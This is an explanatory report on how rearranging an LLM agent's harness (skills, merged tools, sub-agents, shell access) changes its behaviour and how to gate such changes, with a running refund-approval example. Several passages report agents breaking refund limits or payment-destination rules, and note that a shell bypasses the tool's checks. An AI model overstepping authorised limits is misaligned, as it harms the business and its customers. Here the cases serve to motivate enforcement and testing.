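# Testing and Release Gates for Changes to the Architecture of LLM Agents

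## What is an agent's architecture, and what counts as a change to it?

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text. It cannot issue a refund, open a file or search the web on its own. An LLM agent is a language model that runs in a loop with software that carries out the actions the model requests and feeds back the results. One question from a user can set off dozens of actions before an answer appears. Developers call the software around the model the harness, or sometimes the scaffold. It consists of the instructions, the tools, the handling of text and memory, the control flow and the checks. An agent's architecture is how the harness divides up the work, meaning where each capability and rule sits and how the parts connect.

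Developers often rearrange these parts. They move a long passage of instructions into a separate file, merge five tools into one, or hand a job to a second agent and later take it back. These changes leave the agent's duties the same, but they alter what text the model reads and when, so it may act differently. Some teams therefore test them before release, much as they would test a new refund rule.

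### How an agent runs

An online shop might have a support agent that can look up orders and pay refunds. A customer writes that a 260-euro coffee machine arrived broken. *How the agent loop works*, from Anthropic's developer documentation, divides what happens next into five steps. The model receives the customer's message along with the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the tool definitions and any earlier conversation. It responds with text, a tool request or both, and in this case it requests the order record. The harness runs the lookup and adds the result to the conversation. The model then reads the whole conversation again, including the result, and makes its next request. When a response contains no tool request, the loop ends and the customer gets the answer.

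The context is the text the model receives at a given step. The model keeps no memory between steps, so the harness resends the accumulated conversation each time. In Anthropic's harness, every request includes the system prompt and the definitions of the built-in tools, while the conversation grows with each turn. When the context nears its maximum length, the harness compacts it by replacing older messages with a summary, and instructions from early in the conversation can be lost. Anthropic therefore advises developers to keep lasting rules in a file that the harness inserts into every request.

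Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, a study of agents on medical tasks, give the loop a compact formal description. A harness consists of three procedures: C builds the context, U executes the model's action and updates the state, and T determines when to stop. The state s covers the history, the files, any plan, the condition of the outside environment and the remaining budget. In simplified notation, each step runs as follows until T ends the episode:

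- c = C(s): the harness builds the context from the current state;
- a ~ π(· | c): the model draws an action at random from its distribution of responses to that context;
- (o, s′) ~ U(s, a): the harness executes the action, which yields an observation and a new state.

Substituting the first line into the second gives π(a | C(s)) as the probability that the agent requests action a in situation s. The model supplies π and the harness supplies C. A developer can therefore shift this probability by changing C, without changing the model. Changing U affects what happens to the request afterwards. Wang and colleagues accordingly define an agent as a pair of one model and one harness. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* also treats a test as measuring the model and harness together, and it uses "evaluation harness" for the separate software that runs and grades the tests.

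### What the model sees of a tool, a skill and a sub-agent

A tool is a function that the model can call. Before choosing one, the model sees its name, a plain-language description and a schema, which lists the parameters and their types. According to Anthropic's *Define tools*, Anthropic's API puts these definitions in the system prompt before the developer's own text, so a tool description is in effect part of the model's instructions. To use a tool, the model emits a structured request, such as process_refund with an order number and the amount 260. The developer's application runs the code, except for a few tools, such as web search, that run on Anthropic's servers. The result then goes back into the conversation. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that for a tool the developer has written, the model receives only the schema and the result, not the implementation. If a permission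 rule blocks the call, the model receives a rejection message instead of the result and typically tries another approach or reports that it cannot proceed.

A skill is a folder that holds a file of instructions and sometimes scripts and reference documents. Anthropic published the format as an open standard, and Microsoft's agent framework supports the same kind of file. Agent Skills, the standard's website, describes loading in three stages. The model starts with a catalogue of each skill's name and short description, about 50 to 100 tokens (word fragments) per skill. If it judges a skill relevant, it loads the full instructions by reading the file or calling a dedicated tool, and the text enters the conversation as a tool result. Supporting files load only when the instructions refer to them. The same model must then carry out the instructions with whatever tools it has, although the harness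 runs any scripts. A user can also invoke a skill by name, in which case the harness inserts the text without relying on the model to judge its relevance.

A sub-agent is a separate model session with its own context. The main agent, or orchestrator, usually picks a sub-agent by its description, which takes up room in the main context. Anthropic notes that the sub-agent's own system prompt loads only when that sub-agent runs. The orchestrator then writes a task message, which is the handoff (the message or document by which one agent passes work to another). In the standard arrangement, the orchestrator passes down nothing else. According to Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, the sub-agent starts with its own system prompt, the task message, tool definitions and, by default, the project's shared instruction file. It does not receive the orchestrator's system prompt, the conversation or earlier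 tool results. The sub-agent runs its own loop, which may go through dozens of files, and returns only its final message. The orchestrator may condense that message further before the user sees it. A variant called a fork starts with a copy of the whole conversation so far.

In all three cases, the model chooses mostly on the basis of a short description. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (Li, 2026) defines a skill as a descriptor, a set of instructions and a backend (an external tool, or nothing if the model does the work in its own text), and notes that selection depends primarily on the descriptor. If a sentence moves from the descriptor into the instructions, the model can no longer use it when choosing a skill, even though the wording is unchanged.

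### The usual moves

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a framework for testing agents after changes, describes an agent as a tuple A = (π, T, μ, ω), where π is the prompt, T is the set of tools, μ is the model with its version and sampling settings, and ω is the orchestration logic, meaning the control flow that governs tool selection and multi-step execution. (T and π had different meanings in the formula for the loop.) The tuple has no separate element for skills or sub-agents. A skill's description is part of the prompt or of a tool's description, the means of loading the skill is part of T, and the code that finds skills and manages their text is part of ω. A sub-agent is a second complete tuple that the orchestrator reaches through an entry in T.

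Five moves account for much of the rearranging. In each of them μ stays the same.

| Move | Prompt (π) | Tools (T) | Orchestration (ω) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt text into a skill | Loses the text; a name and short description usually take its place | Gains a loading tool, unless the model can already read files | Must find skills and keep or drop their text during compaction |
| Several tools merged into one | Same, unless it mentions the old names | Fewer names, one larger schema | New routing; permission rules that use the old names need rewriting |
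| Custom tools replaced by code execution | Often gains directions that tool descriptions used to carry | A command shell and a file system in place of specific functions | Permissions and isolation must now limit commands |
| Tool turned into a sub-agent | Same, or gains advice on when to delegate | A free-text task replaces typed parameters | Starts a second loop with its own prompt and tools |
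| Sub-agent folded back into the main agent | Gains the sub-agent's instructions, directly or as a skill | Gains the sub-agent's tools, loses the delegation call | One loop and one history instead of two |

Developers make these moves mostly for practical reasons. System prompts grow as an agent takes on more kinds of task, and Strands Agents, an agent framework, recommends using skills to keep specialised instructions out of the prompt until the agent needs them. Anthropic's *Skills explained* (2025) advises users who keep typing the same prompt to turn it into a skill. Anthropic's advice on tool definitions is to replace separate tools for creating, reviewing and merging a code change with a single tool that has an "action" parameter, because an agent with fewer tools is less likely to be confused about which to pick.

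Moving to code execution is a larger change, because a shell lets the model run any command the permissions allow, while a tool schema limits it to the parameters of one function. Anthropic's *Building agents with Skills* (2026) describes how the company stopped building a separate agent for each field, with its own tools, in favour of a general agent that works through a command shell and a file system. In its example, the model kept writing the same script for styling slides from scratch, so the developers had it save the script inside a skill, where a line of the documentation now points to it.

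Turning a tool into a sub-agent replaces fixed code with a second model session. This helps when the job needs judgement or would fill the main context with intermediate results. The developer can also specify a different model in the sub-agent's definition. If they do, both the architecture and the model have changed, and a test of the result cannot separate their effects.

The reverse change, merging several agents into one, has the most careful theory. Li calls it compilation and describes three phases. The developer extracts the separate capabilities from each agent's role description, assigns each one either an external tool or no backend, and then writes into each skill what its output must look like for the next skill to use it. This text replaces the communication between agents. Li counts the result as faithful only if the single agent produces the same distribution of outputs as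 the group did on every task. Li says this is possible when three conditions hold: the agents' exchanges can run in sequence without loss of information, every output depends only on a history that all agents share, and all agents use the same model. Debates between opposed agents and independent parallel attempts at one problem don't meet these conditions. On a strict reading, the ordinary sub-agent described above doesn't either, because it works from a context that the orchestrator does not share and does not pass on its intermediate steps. Merging it back into the orchestrator gives the agent that does the work more to read than before.

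An architecture change, then, is a change to where a capability or rule lives in the harness, or to how the parts connect, while the model stays the same. Swapping the model is a different kind of change, and so is rewriting a rule where it stands. The line is less clean in practice than in the definition: nobody can move a passage into a skill without also writing a description for it, and that description is new text. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, draw a wider boundary for record-keeping. They divide the harness into eight components:

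- orchestration and planning
- context and memory
- tool and action interfaces
- operational knowledge, by which they mean lasting instructions and procedures
- sandboxing
- the permission model
- verification and observability
- the execution runtime

In their scheme, a change is material if it alters the configuration of any of these, the model paired with the harness, or the ability to retain and reverse changes. All five moves qualify, as would a change to a permission rule alone, which a team can easily overlook if it thinks of its agent as a prompt and a list of tools.

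### One rule in four places

Suppose the shop requires a supervisor's approval for refunds above 200 euros, and the customer with the broken coffee machine wants 260 euros back. The developer can put this rule in any of four places and can use the same wording in each, but the steps between the rule and the payment differ every time.

When the sentence is in the system prompt, it is part of every request to the model. The model can read it both when first answering the customer and when filling in the amount, and compaction does not remove it. But nothing enforces it, so if the model emits a refund request for 260 euros without asking anyone, the harness executes the request. Gertler and colleagues make the general point that such written guidance is context the model can read, and that a mandatory check needs a control outside the model's discretion.

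Suppose the developer moves the sentence into a skill on refunds and returns. At the start of the conversation, the model sees only a line such as "how to handle refunds and returns". It must now load the skill as well as follow the rule. If it calls the refund tool without loading the skill, the rule never enters the context. Once the skill is loaded, the sentence is part of a tool result, so a later compaction can remove it. Agent Skills recommends that harnesses exempt skill text from compaction, and warns that losing it produces no visible error.

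The refund tool's code instead checks whether the amount is over 200 euros and, if it is and no approval is on record, returns a message that a supervisor must approve the refund. This check runs on every call, regardless of what is in the model's context. In the notation of Wang and colleagues, the rule has moved from C to U. But the model has no information about the rule unless the tool's description or the refusal message mentions it, so it may promise the customer 260 euros before the tool refuses the payment. The code also checks only the conditions its author wrote. Two refunds of 130 euros on the same order both pass unless the function adds them up, and a second route to the money, such as a store-credit tool or a shell with access to the payment system, bypasses the check. A developer can get much the same effect with a hook, a piece of code that the harness runs before a tool call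 and that can block the call.

The last option is a refund sub-agent with the rule in its system prompt. The sub-agent always has the rule in its context, but the orchestrator, which talks to the customer, sees only the sub-agent's description. The sub-agent knows only what the orchestrator tells it about the case in the handoff. If the orchestrator writes "refund order 1182, item arrived broken" and leaves out that a supervisor approved the payment ten minutes ago, the sub-agent can't see the approval in the earlier conversation. If the orchestrator wrongly writes that approval exists, the sub-agent may be unable to check. The rule is still only text, so the sub-agent can ignore it, and if the developer forgot to remove the refund tool from the orchestrator, the orchestrator can issue the refund without delegating.

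### Two senses of policy, and three terms from testing

The sentence about 200 euros is a written policy, a rule in words that the agent is supposed to follow. The agent's behavioural policy is how it actually tends to act in each situation, for instance how often it pays 260 euros without approval, or how often it unnecessarily asks a supervisor to approve 150. The written policy is identical in all four placements, but the behavioural policy may differ, and how much it differs has to be measured.

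The literature does not use separate terms for the two senses of "policy". Li uses "behavioral policy" for the written instructions that govern an agent's reasoning, which is nearly the opposite of its meaning here. Wang and colleagues follow reinforcement learning, where a policy is a probability distribution over actions, and use π for the model's response distribution. Their usage is closer to behavioural policy as meant here, but an agent's behaviour also depends on the harness. For example, if the tool's code blocks forbidden refunds, the model might request one in half of all cases without any being paid.

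A tester needs the trace to notice such a difference. The trace is the recorded sequence of the agent's steps, tool calls and results in one run. Bhardwaj defines it as a list of steps, each with the action, the tool if any, the output and the cost. Anthropic's guide to evaluations separates the trace from the outcome, which is the final state of the world. For example, an agent can end by saying it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. The guide's sample test for a support agent requires the trace to contain an identity check and a refund call with an amount of 100 or less, and separately checks that the refund went through.

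A regression is something that worked before a change and works less well after it. In ordinary software, one failing test can establish a regression, but an agent's answers to the same input vary from run to run. Bhardwaj therefore defines a regression as a drop in the success rate of more than a margin δ, which the tester chooses beforehand. Suppose an agent sought approval for large refunds in 97% of cases before a change and 91% after it. With a margin of five percentage points, this six-point drop is a regression. Because testers can only estimate these rates from a limited number of runs, Bhardwaj's framework allows a third verdict, "inconclusive", in addition to pass and fail.

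A release gate is a rule that determines from test results whether a change ships, waits or goes back. A gate for the refund rule might hold the new version if the rate of unapproved payments above 200 euros rises by more than one percentage point, and require more tests if the results are inconclusive. The team has to write the gate down before seeing the results, because afterwards people who want to ship can find almost any number acceptable.

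## How does changing the set of tools change what the agent chooses?

The model picks a tool by comparing the user's request with the name, description and schema of every available tool, then fills in the parameters. It never sees the code, so editing any of those texts can change which tool it picks even if the underlying function is unchanged. Adding a new tool can also draw calls away from existing ones.

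### Small edits that redirect calls

Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, measured how strongly each kind of edit affects which tool a model chooses. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard for connecting applications to tools that other people have written. Among the MCP tools they examined, 169 were named send_email, and these used 78 different sets of parameters. For five jobs, such as sending an email or placing an order, they built candidates that were identical except in one field: server name, tool name, description or schema. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini, then chose between two, three or five candidates for each of 50 requests per job. Every candidate could do the job, so no choice was wrong. They rotated the order of the list because models favour tools near the top.

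They described the choices with a standard statistical model:

Pr(tool i) = exp(βxᵢ + γᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βxⱼ + γⱼ)

Here xᵢ is 1 if tool i has the more common form of the field (or, for descriptions, the fuller form) and 0 if not. β is the strength of the preference for that form, and γᵢ is the effect of position i in the list. For schemas, the median size of the statistically clear effects was 3.82, which means the model picks the favoured of two tools in equally good positions about 98% of the time. For server names the median was 1.48, or about 81% of the time. Tool names had a clear effect in only 6 of 29 estimates. When two candidates differed only in name, position mostly determined the choice. In the order-placing job, all five models chose the first-listed tool in 92% to 100% of trials.

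The sharpest result came from renaming one parameter. When the "to" field in one of two email tools was renamed "recipient_id", the models selected that tool in only 1% to 10% of trials. When the field was renamed "receiver", they selected it in 35% to 51%, although that word did not appear in the requests either. This is probably because "recipient_id" suggests a database identifier, and the user had supplied an email address. Adding the same short description to the matching fields of both tools made the models choose them about equally often again.

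A name can also lead a model to choose a tool that cannot do the whole task. In the test above, either tool would have sent the email. Li and colleagues then gave one tool an optional "cc" field and asked the models to send a copy to a second person. All five models chose that tool every time, even when it was listed second. When the same tool also used the name "recipient_id", three of the five chose it in only 53% to 67% of trials and otherwise picked the tool that could not send the copy.

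The study looked only at the first tool call, ran no tools, and tested choices between near-duplicate tools. Such choices are common in an agent that connects to many outside servers and rarer in one that a single team wrote. A single team still faces them when an old refund tool stays live beside its replacement, or when the shop's agent can settle a complaint with either a refund or store credit. Renaming a parameter of the refund tool might then shift customers towards store credit without anyone having intended it.

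### Merging and splitting

Larger rearrangements change what the model has to write as well as what it reads. In *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) use the term schema bias for differences in success between tool sets that permit exactly the same actions. They wrote nine operators that automatically transform a tool set, and used them to produce 32 versions of one set of 168 functions. Some versions merge or split tools. Others add a class name before each tool name, delete the descriptions or reorder the arguments. The most drastic spread one action over several calls, for example by opening a transaction, writing each value separately and then committing. A program translated every call back into the original action, so the tasks and the possible results stayed the same. They tested nine open-weight models on 2,748 tasks with every version, and two closed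 models on the same tasks with thirteen versions.

Success ranged from zero to 97% depending only on the version of the tool set. Splitting tools did little harm, even at ten times the original number. Merging all the functions of a domain into one tool lowered success by a median of 19 points across the nine models. For the two closed models, GPT-6 Luna and GLM-5.3-Flash, the best and worst versions differed by 32 points.

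A merged tool must let the model specify which operation to run, and the layout of its parameters can greatly affect the model's score. Suppose the shop merges its refund, replacement and store-credit tools into one called resolve_order. In a flat layout, the model sets an "operation" field and fills in fields such as "refund::amount". In a nested layout, it sets "operation" and puts everything else into one shared "arguments" object. Qwen3.5-27B lost 1 point on the fully merged tools with the flat layout and 64 with the nested one. Gemma-4-12B scored zero with the flat layout, but lost only 3 points with a third layout that had a separate object for each operation. No layout was safe for every model, so test results for a merge on one model are weak evidence of how it will perform on another.

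Which functions share a tool also matters. With twelve merged tools in every version, grouping related functions beat random grouping by 6 to 46 points for seven of eight models. This result is consistent with Anthropic's advice to combine related operations in one tool, but it doesn't support merging tools just to shorten the list.

Liu and colleagues repeated the test on existing benchmarks. The table shows Qwen3.5-27B's original score on four of them and how much it changed under each version. τ²-bench retail simulates customer service in a shop, BFCL tests function calling over several turns, AutomationBench uses office automation tools, and MCP-Atlas uses tools from MCP servers.

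| Version of the tools | τ²-bench retail | BFCL | AutomationBench | MCP-Atlas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| All merged into one | −0.30 | −0.67 | −0.44 | −0.26 |
| One merged tool per class | −0.10 | −0.41 | −0.29 | −0.40 |
| Fully split | +0.03 | −0.01 | −0.07 | −0.06 |
| Class name added to tool names | −0.03 | −0.05 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| Descriptions removed | +0.05 | −0.23 | −0.11 | −0.07 |

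The largest of these losses are probably greater than a production agent would see. In these runs, the software dropped any call that did not fit the schema, without returning an error or allowing a retry. In the 2,748-task environment, which did both, the same model lost almost nothing on a flat merge. The comparison is loose because the tasks also differ, but a harness that returns clear errors should recover part of the loss.

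Many failures occurred because the Qwen3 models kept calling the old tool names under the merged version. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced the same failure in *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on household tasks in a text-based simulation with 13 tools, then merged the tools into 5. An agent trained with only brief tool descriptions sent malformed calls in 81% of attempts, often to tools that did not exist, such as GoToLocation, and its success fell by 48 points. The success of an agent trained with fuller descriptions and more information at each step fell by 17 points. Anyone who fine-tunes a model on a set of tools should therefore retest it from scratch after merging them.

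For small models, it can help to rename tools to match what the model already tends to call them. Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools*, asked a model to suggest 32 names for each tool from its description, and adopted the name that most of the suggestions clustered around. Accuracy rose by up to 17 points, and calls to invented tools fell by 80%. The models had 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the benefit may not carry over to larger ones. When Liu and colleagues replaced tool names with meaningless strings but kept the descriptions, Qwen2.5 lost 27 points at 7 billion parameters, 3 at 14 billion and none at 32 billion.

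Liu and colleagues tried several remedies on Qwen3-4B, a small model that scored 0.36 on fully merged tools. One sentence in the prompt explaining how to call the merged tool raised that score by 0.28, and forcing the first call to fit the schema raised it by 0.29. Reinforcement learning on a mixture of seven versions raised it by 0.43 without harming performance on the original version. But training helped only with the kinds of change it had included, so later changes still need testing.

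Running real tasks is a better way to choose between candidate designs before release than checking whether a model can follow each schema on isolated instructions. The isolated checks predicted the ranking of designs only moderately well (a rank correlation of 0.57), while running about 100 real tasks per design gave 0.81, and 800 gave 0.92. The isolated checks fail because a model can follow a procedure when tested on it alone and still fail the tasks that need it. Qwen3-4B, for example, followed the transaction procedure correctly in 97% of isolated instructions but completed 28% of the tasks that needed it.

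### Crowding

In the study by Liu and colleagues, some models did worse in the version that added class names to the tools. The longer list of tools caused the drop, not the names, because this version showed all 168 functions at once while the original showed only those of one domain. Longer lists make choosing harder, an effect known as crowding.

Xiaoxiao Li, whose theory of merging several agents into one leaves the merged agent with a long list of skills, proposed a formula for it:

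accuracy ≈ α / (1 + (N/κ)^γ) − ε·I

N is the number of skills, and α is the accuracy with a short list. κ is the number of skills at which the first term has fallen to half of α, and γ sets how steeply it falls. I measures how similar the skills are, and ε sets how much that similarity lowers accuracy. The test used libraries of 5 to 200 invented skills in eight fields, such as mathematics and translation. The model was given the list and a request, and had to answer with one skill's identifier. The fitted κ was 91.8 for GPT-4o-mini and 83.5 for GPT-4o.

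Accuracy stayed above 90% up to 20 skills, declined steadily beyond 30 and reached about 20% at 200. The fitted thresholds of 84 and 92 skills are not safe limits, because at that size the model already picks wrongly about half the time. Li describes the pattern as a phase transition, but the fitted exponents, 1.72 and 1.56, give a decline that is more gradual than sudden. The fitted curve also leaves out the similarity term, so both thresholds apply only to this particular mixture of skills.

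A second experiment suggests that the similarity of skills matters more than their number. Li gave some skills a competitor with a similar description but a different function, such as "compute the mean of all values" beside "add all numbers together". With 20 clearly distinct skills, both models chose correctly every time. When the 20 consisted of 10 skills and 10 competitors, accuracy fell by 18 to 30 points. With two competitors for each of 10 skills, GPT-4o was right 70% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 37%. Putting each skill's full instructions into the list made no measurable difference, which is evidence against text length as the cause. For the shop, adding a store credit tool that resembles the refund tool is likely to cause more wrong choices than adding five tools for printing shipping labels.

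Both of those models date from 2024, and newer ones still suffer from crowding, though less uniformly:

- *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) reports falling accuracy across model families in lists of up to 640 options, including for a strong closed model. In tests on the small Llama-3.1-8B, step-by-step reasoning and self-critique did not stop the decline.
- In *SkillBrowser* (2026), Qwen3.6-Plus loaded the skill it needed in 71.2% of cases with 4 descriptions on display and in 7.1% with 512.
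- *TRACER* (2026) presents a method that shows the model 5 tools out of 128. This raised GPT-5.4's accuracy in choosing tools by 4.7 points and made no clear difference to Grok-4. On a banking benchmark, both models did better with the full list.
- *EarthVerse* (2026), a benchmark for scientific agents, found a loss of 9.8 points when the tool list grew from 6 to 170. The decline was uneven, and its explanation resembles Li's: the extra tools offered neighbouring methods with different assumptions, and the agent mixed their results.

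Many failures with skills happen because the model loads none of them. In *Lost in Implicit Routing* (2026), the share of runs with no skill loaded rose from 9.2% to 50.8% after 1,000 irrelevant skills were added.

A larger skill library can lower performance because the agent chooses the wrong skill or because the context is longer, and few studies separate the two effects. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026), a review, discusses one that did. The study started with 38 pairs of task and model in which every skill had helped, then enlarged the library to 202 skills. Selection accounted for an estimated 14 points of the resulting loss (95% interval 6 to 26) and the extra context for 7, an estimate compatible with zero. Some of the loss may be an artefact. If the same runs were used both to pick the helpful skills and to measure their benefit, some skills may have looked helpful by luck,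 and scores would then drop on new runs even without a larger library.

The usual remedies are to group the options or to hide most of them. When Li had the models choose a category first and then a skill within it, GPT-4o-mini rose from about 45% to about 84% in libraries of 60 or more skills, and GPT-4o rose from 63% to 72%. Hiding tools risks leaving the right one off the shortlist. In *Beyond Plain MCP* (2026), the shortlist contained only 65% of the needed tools when there were 200 to choose from, and 44% when there were 2,000. Showing all the tools was impossible at that size because their definitions overflowed the context of the model, Qwen3.8-27B. With a shortlist and a limited fallback that let it search the full catalogue by writing code, the agent completed 9 of 10 tasks, though 10 tasks in a single run is weak evidence.

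Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent* (2026) reports that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, has about 20 tools and that the bar for adding another is high. It also describes a case in which the team tried to avoid adding a tool. They wanted the model to ask users questions, so they added a list of questions to the tool it uses to submit a plan. This confused the model, because it had to deliver a plan and questions about that plan in the same call. A separate tool for questions worked. The account includes no measurements, but it fits the other results: a parameter that gives a tool a second purpose can cause more problems than an extra tool.

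### Replacing tools with code execution

The shortest possible tool list has one entry, a shell in which the model writes and runs its own commands. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) compared this with custom tools on two benchmarks of office work. With the shell, the median task on TheAgentCompany fell from 14.0 calls to 12.8, and the text of calls and results fell from 19,600 tokens to 9,000. Exact repeats of an earlier call fell from 16.2% to 0.3%. On APEX-Agents, calls fell from 13.0 to 7.5. The share of calls that ran without error hardly changed on either benchmark.

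Agents also take coarser actions when they have only a shell. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) gave four models either a full set of tools or only a shell. With only the shell, Nemotron-3 550B returned 1.5 times per task to files it had already edited, compared with 4.6 times with the full set. But 76% of its file-writing actions created or replaced a whole file, up from 51%. Taking fewer, larger steps saves effort but leaves fewer points at which a check can interrupt the agent.

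Replacing a specific tool with a general one can remove safeguards. Suppose process_refund accepts one order number and one amount. Its code confirms that the order belongs to the customer, that it has not already been refunded and that the amount does not exceed the price paid. For refunds above 200 euros, it also checks for a supervisor's approval. If the developers replace this tool with a shell and a key to the payment service, the model can refund 260 euros with a short script, and none of those checks run unless the payment service repeats them. A permission rule that pauses the agent before process_refund no longer triggers, because every action is now a shell command. The trace is also harder to read, since one command can loop over forty orders, and a test that counts refund calls will find none.

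Using a shell doesn't make any of this inevitable. The developers can keep process_refund as a program that the model runs from the command line, and make the payment key available only to that program. The model can then use the program in any script it writes, and every payment still passes through the checks. The old tool was also the only place where the shop enforced its rules, so the developers must not treat it as a mere convenience for the model.

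### Putting the rule into the tool

The opposite change is to make the tool enforce a rule that was previously only in the prompt. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls prompt-only rules "Pretty Please" enforcement and advises against relying on them where a hard mechanism is available. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), a retail agent's system prompt required refunds to go to the original payment method or a gift card. When a customer asked for a refund to a PayPal account instead, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke the rule. The fix was a condition on the tool call that compares the requested destination with the order's record.

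*Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) comes closest to the shop's problem. In its test, an operator demands an immediate refund of 1,200 dollars, but the agent's role allows only 500. When the refund tool had no limit of its own, the agent issued a refund in 54 of 60 trials. When the platform enforced the limit, the agent issued no refund above 500 dollars, but the model still had to judge what to do within that limit. It handled the case correctly in 48 trials, but in nine others it paid a partial refund that the customer had not agreed to.

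For the shop's rule, the new code in process_refund would run in this order:

1. Add the requested amount to any earlier refunds on the same order.
2. If the total is 200 euros or less, pay.
3. If it is more, look in the approval system for a supervisor's decision on this order.
4. If there is one and it covers the total, pay. If not, refuse and return a message.

The first step closes the loophole of issuing two refunds of 130 euros. In the third step, the code looks up the approval itself. If the model had to fill in a required "approval_id" parameter instead, it could invent a value. The new parameter would also change the schema, and the "recipient_id" result suggests that an unfamiliar identifier can make the model less likely to select a tool.

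The message in the last step deserves as much care as the code, because it is the part of the rule that the model reads. If the message is only "refused", the model may try again or switch to store credit. *LedgerAgent* (2026) includes a case in which the message led the model to correct its call. The model proposed to refund $989.70 to a customer's Mastercard, although the customer had paid by gift card. The check found the mismatch in the payment record and sent the call back for revision. The model explained the rule, the customer agreed to a refund to the gift card, and the second call went through.

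*NOMOS* (2026) turns the sentences of a written policy into checks on particular tools, but some sentences are harder to convert than others. "Each reservation can have at most five passengers" becomes a check on the passenger count in the booking tool. Requiring the user's explicit "yes" before any change to a booking is harder, because the check must cover six tools and use evidence from the conversation, where a vague "sounds good, I suppose" may or may not count. A rule such as "be generous with loyal customers" has no condition that code could test.

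The sentence can stay in the prompt even where a check exists, to make the agent less likely to promise money that the tool will refuse. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) kept the full written policy in place and added checks at each call. In simulated customer service, compliance improved and the agents still completed their tasks. The median check took less than a millisecond.

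## What happens to an instruction when it moves out of the system prompt?

A rule that moves from the system prompt into a skill, a tool description or a project file still works only if the model reads and follows it, unlike a rule written into a tool's code. The move can change the rule's effect in three ways. The model may never load the rule. If it does, it may give the rule less weight than it would in the system prompt. The rule also no longer competes with the other rules in that prompt, which can help. Loading is mainly a problem for skills, because harnesses normally put tool descriptions and the main project file (usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md) into the context from the start.

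### Text that never loads

Vercel's *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals* describes a test of a coding agent on Next.js, the company's web framework. The model's training data did not cover the framework's newest functions, so the agent needed documentation to use them correctly. Vercel supplied the documentation either as a skill or as an index in AGENTS.md that listed where to find each document.

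| Set-up | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| No documentation | 53% |
| Skill | 53% |
| Skill, plus an instruction in AGENTS.md to use it | 79% |
| Index in AGENTS.md | 100% |

The agent never opened the skill in 56% of cases. Adding an instruction to open it raised the rate at which the agent did so above 95%, but the outcome depended on the instruction's wording. In one test, an agent told to open the skill first wrote the page correctly but missed a necessary change to the configuration file. An agent told to explore the project first got both right.

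The test suite was probably small. All the published pass rates match whole numbers of tests out of 19, and if there were 19 tests, the gap between 79% and 100% is four tests. The index also came with an instruction to rely on the documentation over the model's own memory, so location was not the only difference. Loading failures alone do not explain why the skill failed to raise the pass rate, because the agent opened it in 44% of cases.

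Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *SkillsBench*. Supplying skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5% across 87 tasks and 18 combinations of model and harness, and they conclude that finding the right skill is usually not the bottleneck. But each task came with hand-picked skills. *SkillBuffBench* (2026), a benchmark proposal, notes that almost all evidence for skills comes from such settings, whereas a deployed agent chooses from whatever library is installed.

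*Lost in Implicit Routing* used 82 of the same tasks and added unrelated skills. The share of runs in which agents loaded no skill rose from 9% to 28% with 100 added skills, and to about half with 1,000. Task success fell less steeply. With 1,000 added skills, the chance of at least one success in three attempts fell from 51.6% to 38.6%. On a smaller set of tasks, the share of needed skills that Claude Opus 4.6 loaded fell from 81% to 31%, but its success rate fell only from 64.9% to 62.2%.

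A capable model can often complete a task without reading the skill, which is harmless if the skill contains know-how but not if it contains a rule. For example, an agent that refunds 260 euros without reading the approval rule will still pass a test that checks only whether the customer got the money.

Models seem to choose skills less well when they are also reading files and planning commands. When the same models only had to choose skills from the full list of more than 1,000, they picked 73.9% of the needed ones, compared with the 27.4% they loaded while working on the task. Unclear descriptions were therefore not the main cause. Telling agents to consider skills before starting raised the share of needed skills loaded from 18.6% to 44.6% on a ten-task subset, which still left more than half unloaded. In one of these runs, GLM-5 wrote that it would load three skills but opened only the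 first.

Whether a model loads a skill also depends on the harness. *Skill-Use* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 177 tasks, each of which called for a particular skill. GLM-5.1 opened that skill in 32% of runs in Claude Code and 71% in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Claude Opus 4.7 opened it more often in Claude Code (97%) than in Codex (84%). A team therefore needs to measure loading in its own harness.

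One remedy is to have the harness choose a few skills before the agent starts. With 1,000 unrelated skills installed, a separate model call that preselected up to five skills raised GLM-5's success rate from 42.7% to 58.5%. As with tools, the shortlist can leave out the right skill. Kolluru and Sportsman (2026), in *Comparative Approaches to Agent Retrieval over Large Skill Libraries*, searched a library of 690 skills and found the right one among the top five results for 73.5% of queries.

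### How much weight a loaded rule carries

Han and colleagues also tested whether a skill's instructions work less well when the model has to open them itself. They ran each task twice in Codex with the same model. One run listed only the skill's name, description and location, and the other put its full text into the initial instructions. Having the full text from the start made models more likely to use the skill. But among tasks where the model used the skill both times, it followed the instructions about equally well. So the location of an instruction seems to make little difference once the text is in context, at least when nothing contradicts the instruction.

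Either way, agents were far from perfect at following the instructions. Even in runs where the agent opened the skill, no combination of model and harness met more than 64% of the procedural requirements on average. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) classified failures and found that agents misapplied or ignored a skill's guidance in 10.0% of cases with skills. Often the guidance was plausible, but the agent applied it mechanically or missed a condition.

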